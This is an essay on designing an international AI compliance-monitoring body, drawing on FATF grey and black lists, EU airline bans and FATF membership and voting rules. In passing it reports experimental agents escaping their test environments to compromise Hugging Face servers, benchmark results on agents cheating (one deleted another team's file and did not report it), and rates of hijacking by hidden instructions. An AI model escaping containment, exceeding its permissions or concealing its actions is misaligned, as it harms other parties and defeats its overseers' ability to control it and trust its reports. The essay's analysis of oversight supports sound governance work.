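# International bodies that monitor AI compliance: membership, listing criteria and host forums

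## What a compliance-monitoring body does, and where plans for one stand

A compliance-monitoring body is an international organisation that checks whether states or companies keep to an agreed standard and publishes the results. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states supervise air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews national controls on money laundering. As of December 2026, no such body exists for artificial intelligence, but heads of government, scientists and several frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) called for some version of one during the year.

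A compliance-monitoring regime has four parts: a written standard for what the parties must do, monitoring to gather evidence on whether they do it, a published judgment on each party, and consequences, meaning that other states, banks or buyers treat a party differently because of the judgment. A standard alone is a pledge. With monitoring, members learn who breaks the pledge, but outsiders do not, and a government that ignores a confidential report loses little. Publication lets outsiders act on the findings, and the consequences give the party a reason to take them seriously. Most plans for AI include only standards and some form of checking.

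### FATF as a working example

FATF has all four parts. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded it in 1989. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations, under which governments should, among other things, make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to identify their customers, and let investigators find out who really owns a company.

FATF monitors its members through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other members review one member's compliance. They assess separately whether the required laws exist and whether those laws produce results. The plenary, where members meet three times a year to make FATF's decisions, then adopts the report. Rich members are evaluated too. The plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and on Mexico and the United States in October, as The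 Tribune reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

A jurisdiction with poor results can end up on one of two public lists. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", holds those with serious shortcomings that have agreed to an action plan with dated tasks. The black list holds those that are not fixing their serious shortcomings, and FATF asks other states to act against them. The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June the plenary added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, which left the total at 22. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries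 from Its Grey List* (2026). The grey list now has 18 names, and the black list still has three: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the grey list followed the process FATF intends. FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024 after finding weaknesses in how it detected illicit transactions, and the government agreed to an action plan covering bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete, which led to an on-site visit. Assessors checked that the reforms were under way and could last, and the October plenary then removed the country from the list (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026).

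FATF cannot fine anyone or stop a payment. The pressure comes from national regulators and banks. Foreign banks may check transactions from a grey-listed country more closely, which causes delays and adds costs. The listing does not oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to that country, because they are bound by American law, as The National Law Review points out. FATF asks for stronger measures against black-listed countries, with extra checks on dealings with Myanmar, in proportion to the risk, and countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It has warned Myanmar that it will consider countermeasures there too if it sees no further progress by February 2027.

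### Why governments want something similar for AI

One reason is that harm from AI can spread beyond the country whose rules allowed it. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, as dpa-AFX reported in *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Both companies are American, but agents with an internet connection could as easily have reached a server in another country, whose government would have had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

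The other reason is the fear of being undercut. Suppose one state makes developers test every model before release, and the tests take three months. If a rival state requires no tests, its developers release first, investors notice, and the strict state comes under pressure to relax its rules. Governments can foresee this, so each may hold back even if all of them would prefer strict rules everywhere. In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

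Developers say they face the same problem with one another. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". A monitoring body would let a strict state see whether the others are keeping the rule, though the temptation to cheat would remain. Without that knowledge, a state takes a risk by being strict.

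### The calls of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of AI companies, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to have them working by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms" (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). They did not specify what the red lines should be. With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement.

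On 4 June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, about the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. The company argued that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", a line quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. According to EM360Tech, Anthropic wanted any slowdown to include several well-resourced developers in several countries, with agreed conditions for starting and ending it and somebody to check compliance.

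Altman and Pachocki followed on 8 June, proposing "an international organization that helps coordinate leading AI efforts" as an eventual way to make a catastrophe less likely. They wrote that one of its goals should be to enable joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say who would belong to it, how it would know what a laboratory was doing, or what would happen to a developer that refused to slow down.

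The companies' more concrete plans are less international. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that on 17 June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition under American leadership to set rules and standards. By mid-July all three companies had published plans. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role in that body, according to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

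In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, and he expected industry to provide most of the money. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The charge may be unfair, but outsiders have little reason to trust the body's verdict on Google if Google helps fund it and helped write its rules.

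Governments issued their own call on 21 September, the day before leaders began speaking at the UN General Assembly. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched a one-page text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

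Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates what the Call does. The IAEA has agreements that let it send inspectors into a country, whereas the Call's signatories make no binding commitments, create no agency and name no threshold. Even under the institution they describe, crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting.

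One of their less noticed requests, that countries in every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation, may be important. FATF's president said in October, The Tribune reported, that FATF's reviewers and their regional counterparts had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. A monitoring body that grades states without helping the weakest ones can expect similar results.

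The scientists' letter of 13 October is narrower but gives more detail on how a body would work. Its 463 signatories, from 34 countries, include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers to "air-gap" models capable of cyberattacks, cutting them off from outside networks until there are safe ways to connect them. An international body would standardise those safer ways and "record and track containment failures". Developers would have to report such failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public, according to dpa-AFX. The letter therefore covers standards, monitoring and publication, but only for containment failures. Its three recommendations rely on developers' own reports, with no inspections to catch a developer that does not report. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has attributed the recent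 incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The developers promised to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive test results into a public repository in a standard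 format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They will study a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

The French presidency's communiqué had no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents, but he told Global News that "it will never work" without a means of enforcement and people to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

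Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. None of the other leaders has come as close to proposing a penalty for staying out. But the penalty would apply to those who refuse to sign, and a company that signed and then broke its promises would keep its market access unless someone was responsible for detecting the breach.

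Macron addressed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by video on 23 November. At the same summit, Guterres asked states to work out a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk by late 2027, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. By the close of the summit, he was asking states only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to a successor whom the UN had not yet chosen.

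None of these calls includes a grey or black list for AI. The closest proposals are the scientists' register of failures and the Paris repository of test results, which would publish evidence and let readers draw their own conclusions. FATF's members go further by jointly deciding that a particular country falls short and publishing its name. Academic work on AI governance has come closer to this with jurisdictional certification, in which an international body approves a state's system of AI oversight and the state oversees individual firms. There is also no agreement on where to host such a body. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories favor the UN, the American companies favor a coalition led by Washington, and Macron favors his own summits.

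### The American objection

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and its president has rejected the idea. On 22 September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News's *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also wants to stay ahead of China ("Whoever wins AI, WINS!") and attributed warnings about AI to the same people who warned about global warming, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. He thinks the Department of Justice can do any monitoring that is needed.

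Some of this predates the speech. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed cooperation among like-minded nations but said that too many international efforts had pushed "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. Transformer predicted in 2025 that American opposition would keep the red-lines statement from changing much in practice, and so far that prediction has been right.

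Monitoring could help with one of these objections, the fear of losing to China, because limits that each side could verify on the other need not weaken either side's position. That argument might persuade a government that believes the danger is real and doubts only that its rival would hold back, but not one that thinks the warnings are a hoax. Trump has raised both objections. FATF offers little guidance here, because none of the 21 jurisdictions on its two lists is a great power. In AI, Guterres said in Bridgetown, two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to build weapons with the technology.

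China has not signed the Finnish-Norwegian or the Paris text either, although Xi Jinping called in July for international cooperation on AI and said that no single country should dominate it. In September the two governments were discussing a channel for raising AI concerns with each other. Support in Europe is uneven. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call as president of the European Commission, but in October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

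Washington has been less absolute in practice than Trump was in his speech. In September six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. In October the administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing. The Treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting in November, though the United States did not sign. In finance, the country already accepts the kind of international evaluation that Trump refuses for AI. FATF is due to publish its evaluation of American controls on money laundering in December 2026.

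## Choosing what to list: states, developers or models

A grey or black list for AI could hold states responsible for failures by the developers they oversee, or hold the developers responsible directly. It could also name individual models. FATF lists only jurisdictions. Banks handle the laundered money, but FATF leaves each government to deal with its own banks. The most detailed plan for an AI body would also list only jurisdictions.

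### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out jurisdictional certification in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states rather than firms or projects, and would write its standards with national regulators. A state would earn its certificate by putting those standards into law and showing that it could enforce them, probably through a test of outcomes like FATF's effectiveness ratings. Other states would then refuse AI products from uncertified countries.

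Companies would deal only with their national regulator, which would issue licences for models, firms and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, for example 10^24. Before training, it would tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the regulator could check that the run took place on that hardware. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks. After release, the regulator could require safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it.

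The developer's own licence would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Operators of data centres with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence. They would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and turn away unlicensed firms and projects.

Both thresholds are illustrations from 2023, and the one for training is out of date. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, already twenty times the threshold, and described 10^26 as the level that had become standard for extra scrutiny. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure over time. It matters to a designer because it determines how many developers the regime covers, whichever party is listed.

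The IAIO would monitor a firm directly only if the firm's home state asked it to. Trager and colleagues had in mind small and poor states, which could not afford a technical agency of their own. The IAIO would examine the firm, and the state would impose any penalty.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* gives several reasons why its proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) should not oversee firms directly. One is sovereignty, since each state could choose its own legal means of meeting the standard and the IAIO would need no treaty powers over private companies. Another is speed, because a national regulator can act on a violation without waiting for an international decision.

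Secrecy is probably the reason that matters most to governments. An inspector who examines a frontier developer closely enough to judge its safety will learn about its algorithms and training methods, and a hostile state could steal the inspector's records. Trager and colleagues note a widespread belief that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. If national regulators do the inspecting, the secrets stay in a country that already has them. Some would still leak through the technical standards, because people need to know how the best models work to write good standards.

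The speed argument holds only where the regulator wants to act. Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states would soon have licensing systems or something close to them, but at the federal level the United States has September's voluntary accord instead. If the IAIO opened today and applied its own standard, it would probably have to refuse to certify the United States, the country with the most frontier developers.

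### A list with two names on it

Very few companies do frontier work. Belfield argues that governance can focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world", because a frontier training run needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. Those companies are based in even fewer states. Trager and colleagues cite private AI investment in 2022 of about $47 billion in the United States, about $13 billion in China and about $4 billion in Britain, which ranked third.

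FATF can choose from some 200 jurisdictions, and listing one seldom disturbs the rest of the world economy. A list of states that fail to control frontier AI would have two serious candidates, both great powers, and most members would hesitate to vote to list either. A listing would also cover every developer in the country, careful or careless, so foreign buyers could not use it to identify which American companies to avoid.

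Having few states to assess is less of a problem for certification than for listing. A body can review two states as thoroughly as two hundred, and Belfield's design has an international agency certify states even though few companies are involved. Smaller states would also have responsibilities to review, because developers rent computing power abroad and data centres need oversight wherever they are. But the threat of being listed has little effect if nobody believes the body will carry it out.

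Listing developers avoids part of this difficulty. Members could list one American company without listing its competitors, and the competitors might even welcome it. The American government could still treat the listing as an attack on its industry.

### How the EU lists airlines

For 20 years, the European Union has kept a list that names both companies and countries. *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ban "a carrier or all the carriers certified in the same State" from EU airspace on safety grounds.

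A case against one airline rests on its own conduct: inspection findings on its aircraft, accidents that point to deeper faults, bans in other countries, or a failure to fix known problems. A case against all of a state's airlines rests on the conduct of that state's aviation authority, including its results in audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and whether it cooperates when another country raises a concern.

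In November 2026 the Commission renewed its air safety list with 154 airlines on it. According to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026), 126 of them come from 16 states whose authorities the Commission considers inadequate, and 12 of those states are in Africa. The other 28 are 22 certified in Russia and six from elsewhere, according to the June breakdown in The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*.

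The Commission can list a single airline or all the airlines a state certifies, which gives it choices that FATF lacks. When Air Express Algeria failed its safety assessments in June, the Commission banned that airline but not the national carrier, Air Algérie. In Angola it banned the country's airlines in general but exempted TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. It can also widen a ban. The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) announced a ban on one Tanzanian carrier, Air Tanzania, in December 2024. By June 2025 the Commission had found shortcomings in regulation as well as in operations, and it barred every airline that Tanzania certifies.

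State-wide bans can last a long time. The European Commission barred all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026 (*Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). Trager and colleagues mention that after an ICAO audit in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train staff, and ICAO then considered its main safety concern resolved. The EU ban lasted another decade. A Kyrgyz airline with good pilots and sound aircraft could have done little to escape the ban unless the Commission had granted it an exemption like the Angolan one.

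An AI body could not copy the EU's list of banned airlines in full. The EU uses state-wide bans against countries outside the EU, so the Commission does not have to judge EU members, and none of the 16 states under such bans is a major power. Russia comes closest, but the Commission counts the 22 banned Russian airlines among those banned for their own deficiencies. This may only reflect the legal grounds the Commission used, but it fits the idea that a company is easier to list than a powerful state.

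Passengers can also act on an airline's name more easily than on a verdict about a regulator. In a survey the Commission published with the June update, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, although only 12 per cent check the list before they fly.

### One company, two very different models

An airline's flights all depend on the same maintenance and training, but a developer's models can differ from one another much more, as recent test results show. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with a separate report for each model. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheats on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments,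 with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The average is about 30 per cent, which does not describe any of the three accurately. On a different test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an agent, two other Gemini models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time.

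A single grade for Google, good or bad, would therefore mislead buyers, and so would any grade for the United States, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. The developer still matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places on the cheating test, which suggests that some developers' working methods carry over from one model to the next.

The result also depends on the limit the body sets. With a limit of 10 per cent, Neon would pass and Flash would fail. With a limit of 5 per cent, both Google models would fail.

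Models come and go too quickly for a list of them to work, though these figures might seem to favor one. Gray Swan's tracker dates three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on FATF's grey list, and an AI model is likely to be out of date much sooner than that. A model also can't agree to an action plan, so its developer has to promise to retrain or withdraw it.

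A better solution is to list the developer and name the models in the entry. The EU regulation similarly lets the Commission ban an airline partly or totally. If Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash in breach of the standard, an entry could cover Google for that model alone, and buyers of Neon would have no reason to change anything.

### A moved seat, public weights and a state laboratory

Some developers and models do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Shipping has long had a version of this problem. The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for inspecting it, but an owner can often register the ship in a country with light rules and low fees, known as a flag of convenience. Ports in other countries respond by inspecting the ship itself. Trager and colleagues note that ships from a state that does not meet the standards of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's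 shipping agency, risk being detained in foreign ports or refused entry.

A developer could try the same thing by moving its legal seat. Under jurisdictional certification, it would gain nothing by moving to an uncertified state, because it would lose its markets. A certified state with a weak regulator would be more tempting, and the body might not notice until its next review of that state. Even if a developer doesn't move, it can be unclear which state is responsible for it. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is based in California.

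Data centres are harder to move than a registered office. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. So the state that hosts a data centre should answer for the training done there, even if the developer is registered elsewhere. A listed developer should stay listed if it moves to another state. Its listing would also have to cover the whole corporate group, as the World Bank's exclusions of firms can, or the developer could start again through a new subsidiary.

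Models with public weights raise a different problem because the developer cannot recall them. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published model, which takes far less computing power than training it, and releasing a better version does not remove the old one. The licensing scheme of Trager and colleagues relies on regulators controlling access after release, but they cannot do that once the weights are public, so any check has to happen before then.

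Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on the cheating test, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 per cent of cases. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company that self-hosts such a model needs to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

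A warning about a model whose weights have been published should stay up for as long as people use the model. A grey-list entry would not work for this, because it ends when the listed party has fixed the problem, and nobody can fix the copies already in circulation. The monitoring body could instead keep a permanent register of such models alongside its lists. The developer would be grey-listed for its decision to publish the weights, and could leave the list by changing how it makes such decisions.

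State-run laboratories are the hardest case. Trager and colleagues leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, arguing that arms control is slow and that most frontier work is private. They cite an estimate that in 2022 the American government invested about $3 billion in AI and American firms about $47 billion. That balance could change. Belfield proposes that a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies take over frontier training runs. Under this plan, the most powerful models would belong to the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

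Licensing by a national regulator provides little assurance if the regulator and the laboratory answer to the same minister. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspecting would be less credible. The international body should therefore treat a state laboratory that offers its models to the public or sells them abroad as a developer like any other, and do the checking itself.

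Purely military laboratories would be excluded, because no great power will accept anything else for now. This would give states a reason to classify more of their projects as military. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are. That record would at least show how much computing power the excluded laboratories had, but not how they used it.

### Two levels, with different duties

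The evidence points to a list with separate entries for states and developers, each answering for what it controls.

The body would judge a state on its oversight. The state should have laws that put the standard into force and a regulator with the staff and powers to apply them. It should know about every large training run on its territory, investigate serious incidents, and act when a developer breaks the rules. The body would list a state for failing at these tasks, but not for one bad model alone.

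A developer would be accountable for testing its models before release, reporting the results and any incidents truthfully, correcting or withdrawing models that fail, and deciding whether to publish weights. Its entry on the list would name the models concerned.

The EU's experience with airline bans suggests how to connect the listing of developers with the listing of states. If a regulator ignored a finding against one of its developers, or if several developers in one country failed in the same way, the international body would open a case against the state, much as the EU extended its ban on one Tanzanian airline to all of the country's airlines. A developer in a listed state could ask for an exemption like TAAG's by letting the international body monitor it directly. Trager and colleagues would let only the state make that request. Letting developers make it too would give a careful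 company a way to seek an exemption when its state did not, though its government might forbid it to accept the monitoring.

The division also partly addresses the worry about secrets. Outsiders can test a released model without seeing how its developer built it, as Gray Swan does, so much of the evidence against developers would not require inspectors inside the company. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models this way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental, and only somebody with access to the company could have judged the precautions around them beforehand. The national regulator would make those judgments, and the body would grade the regulator's performance.

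If the United States stayed out, as its president has said it will, the body could still list American developers based on public tests, but it would have no such evidence about models they have not released.

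## Deciding who belongs and who votes

A monitoring body could grade the US government's oversight of AI, or list an American developer, only if enough of its members agreed. That depends on whom the founders admit and what voting rules they set.

The founders can start with a small club of states that already agree and admit others later. They can open the body to every state from the start, as ICAO does with its 193 members. Or they can keep decisions within a club and reach everybody else through regional associates, as FATF does now, although it began as a small club.

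Trager and colleagues propose that a core group of experts and states manage the talks on their International AI Organization, with input from all UN members, while a smaller set of states starts work in parallel. This smaller effort would also put pressure on governments that held out in the wider talks, because they would know that the others could go ahead without them.

### From 16 members to 40

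FATF began in July 1989 with 16 members. Its thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), lists them as the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states with relevant experience, including Australia, Spain and Switzerland. Within a year they had agreed on the 40 Recommendations. Twelve more members, most of them also rich, had joined by 1992, and no others joined until Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in 2000. South Africa and Russia followed in 2003, China in 2007, and India and South Korea by 2010.

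This order made the early work easier. Governments with similar banking systems wrote the standard, and the large economies that joined later accepted the existing text. By the time China joined, FATF had revised its Recommendations three times.

A candidate for FATF membership today must be "strategically important", according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. Signs of importance include a large population, a large economy and a developed banking sector. FATF also asks the candidate's ministers to commit in writing to applying its standards and undergoing a mutual evaluation. FATF's president then leads a visit to confirm the commitment and judge whether the country could meet the essential Recommendations within three years. If the visit is successful, the plenary may invite the country to attend as an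 observer, but full membership depends on the evaluation.

Indonesia was an FATF observer by April 2019. After Indonesia's evaluation in February 2023, FATF (2023) said the country still had to work on the membership requirements. It became the 40th member later that year, and ministers welcomed it in a declaration (FATF, 2024). The 40 members are 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council.

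FATF's test for new members gives it influence over countries that want to join. Israel's delegation head called membership "a clear national priority", and Israel rewrote much of its law while seeking to join. Frontier AI states may not want to join an AI body. If that body required an evaluation before membership, it would probably have to start without the United States, which also could not earn a certificate today.

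FATF's founders joined without being evaluated because they had not yet written the standard. They agreed on it in 1990 and began monitoring one another in 1991. An AI body could likewise admit its founders on a written commitment, with a fixed date for their first evaluation. Later applicants would have to be evaluated before joining, which would give hesitant governments a reason to join early.

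### Associates with a voice but no vote

Since 1993 governments have set up nine regional bodies that apply FATF's standards, and together with FATF they now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. The largest, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, reports that it has grown from 13 founding members in 1997 to 42, 12 of which also belong to FATF. The regional bodies evaluate their own members, and by 2004 all the bodies had agreed to use FATF's method. Some also train officials and help governments draft laws, and small states would need the same help with AI.

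FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) makes these regional bodies associate members. They can attend closed sessions of the plenary and join its working groups, but the plenary consists only of FATF's members. Kenya, for example, belongs to a regional body that can speak at the plenary, but Kenya cannot block decisions there. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat.

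Joining a regional body is also not entirely voluntary, because FATF can review a jurisdiction for not taking part in one, and a review can lead to listing. The figure of 200 jurisdictions is therefore good evidence of FATF's reach but weaker evidence that they all agree with its rules.

### The listing of outsiders, 2000 to 2006

FATF's most disputed use of its power began in 2000 with the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories exercise, in which its members examined non-members and published the names of those with serious weaknesses. The first list, in June 2000, named 15 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Panama, Israel and Russia. FATF named 23 in all and removed the last, Myanmar, in October 2006, though Myanmar is now on the black list again.

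The members had written the criteria, chosen whom to examine and judged the results, but the exercise did not apply to them. Critics saw a club of rich countries imposing its rules on poorer ones that had no part in making them. U4's review collects several such criticisms. One scholar argued that unequal bargaining power had shaped the standards to fit the circumstances of developed countries. Another study objected that nobody could formally dispute the plenary's decisions. A UN office for Africa reported that some governments had rushed laws through under threat of sanctions and then failed to apply them because they lacked money, skill or political will.

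FATF's defenders reply that the content of the standard matters more than who voted for it. If every jurisdiction had an equal vote, states with weak controls would help set the standard and could weaken it. Defenders can also point out that all 23 jurisdictions changed enough for FATF to remove them from its list, and that three of them (Russia, Israel and Indonesia) later became members.

The results are less impressive than they look, because FATF decided when a jurisdiction had done enough, and the African evidence suggests that some of the new laws were not put into practice. The argument about watering down the standard is stronger, but it only justifies having a small group write it, not exempting that group from the list.

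FATF later dropped the exemption. In 2007 it replaced the exercise with a review group that applies the same criteria to members and non-members, mainly their evaluation results. In February 2023, on the same day it suspended Russia, FATF added South Africa, a full member, to the grey list. In October 2024 it changed its priorities to review members and high-income countries with poor results first (FATF 2024). It normally leaves the least developed countries out of the review unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk.

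Non-members have also gained more of a voice in FATF, though none of the changes gives them a vote. In February 2026 the plenary agreed on measures to increase the regional bodies' voice (FATF, 2026). In June it launched a Global Strategy Group that brings their chairs together under FATF's president (FATF, 2026). Individual countries can also attend as guests in their own right. Namibia, which left the grey list in June, was a guest at the October plenary, along with Barbados and Thailand (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

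An AI body could improve its plenary by giving each regional associate one full seat. With nine associates and 40 members, the associates could not weaken the standard on their own, but they could help shape it.

### Consensus and the Russian case

FATF's plenary decides by consensus, which U4 notes gives each member a de facto veto. In practice, an isolated objector may give way. In February 2018, according to press reports at the time, China, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia (acting for the Gulf states) opposed a US-backed proposal to grey-list Pakistan. China and Saudi Arabia then dropped their objections, and the listing went ahead despite Türkiye's support for Pakistan.

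Russia had more durable support. FATF responded in stages to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That June it barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023. Russia can no longer attend meetings or see documents, according to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*, but it must still pay its contributions and apply the standards, and it keeps its seat in the Eurasian regional body. FATF reconsiders the suspension at every plenary and renewed it in October 2026.

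FATF (2024), in a statement that reprinted the original decision, gave the war as the reason for suspending Russia and called the war a gross violation of the commitment to cooperation and mutual respect among members. Russia's controls on money laundering had little to do with the decision. The Mandate has no rules on suspension beyond a general power to decide on membership, and FATF seldom publishes detailed accounts of its plenaries, so outsiders can't tell how it reconciled the decision with a rule of consensus. AML Intelligence (2025) reported that Elisa de Anda, then FATF's president, called the step "unprecedented" and different from grey- or black-listing.

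Ukraine wanted FATF to black-list Russia, which would have put pressure on banks in countries that still dealt with Russia. Before the October 2024 plenary, it sent FATF a dossier on Russia's ties with Iran and North Korea, which were both on the black list. The proposal failed because it needed the agreement of all 40 members, according to Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the members that rejected it, AML Intelligence (2024) reported, citing Reuters. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, described FATF as "fractured in matters of geopolitics" in Politico Europe's *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist* (2024).

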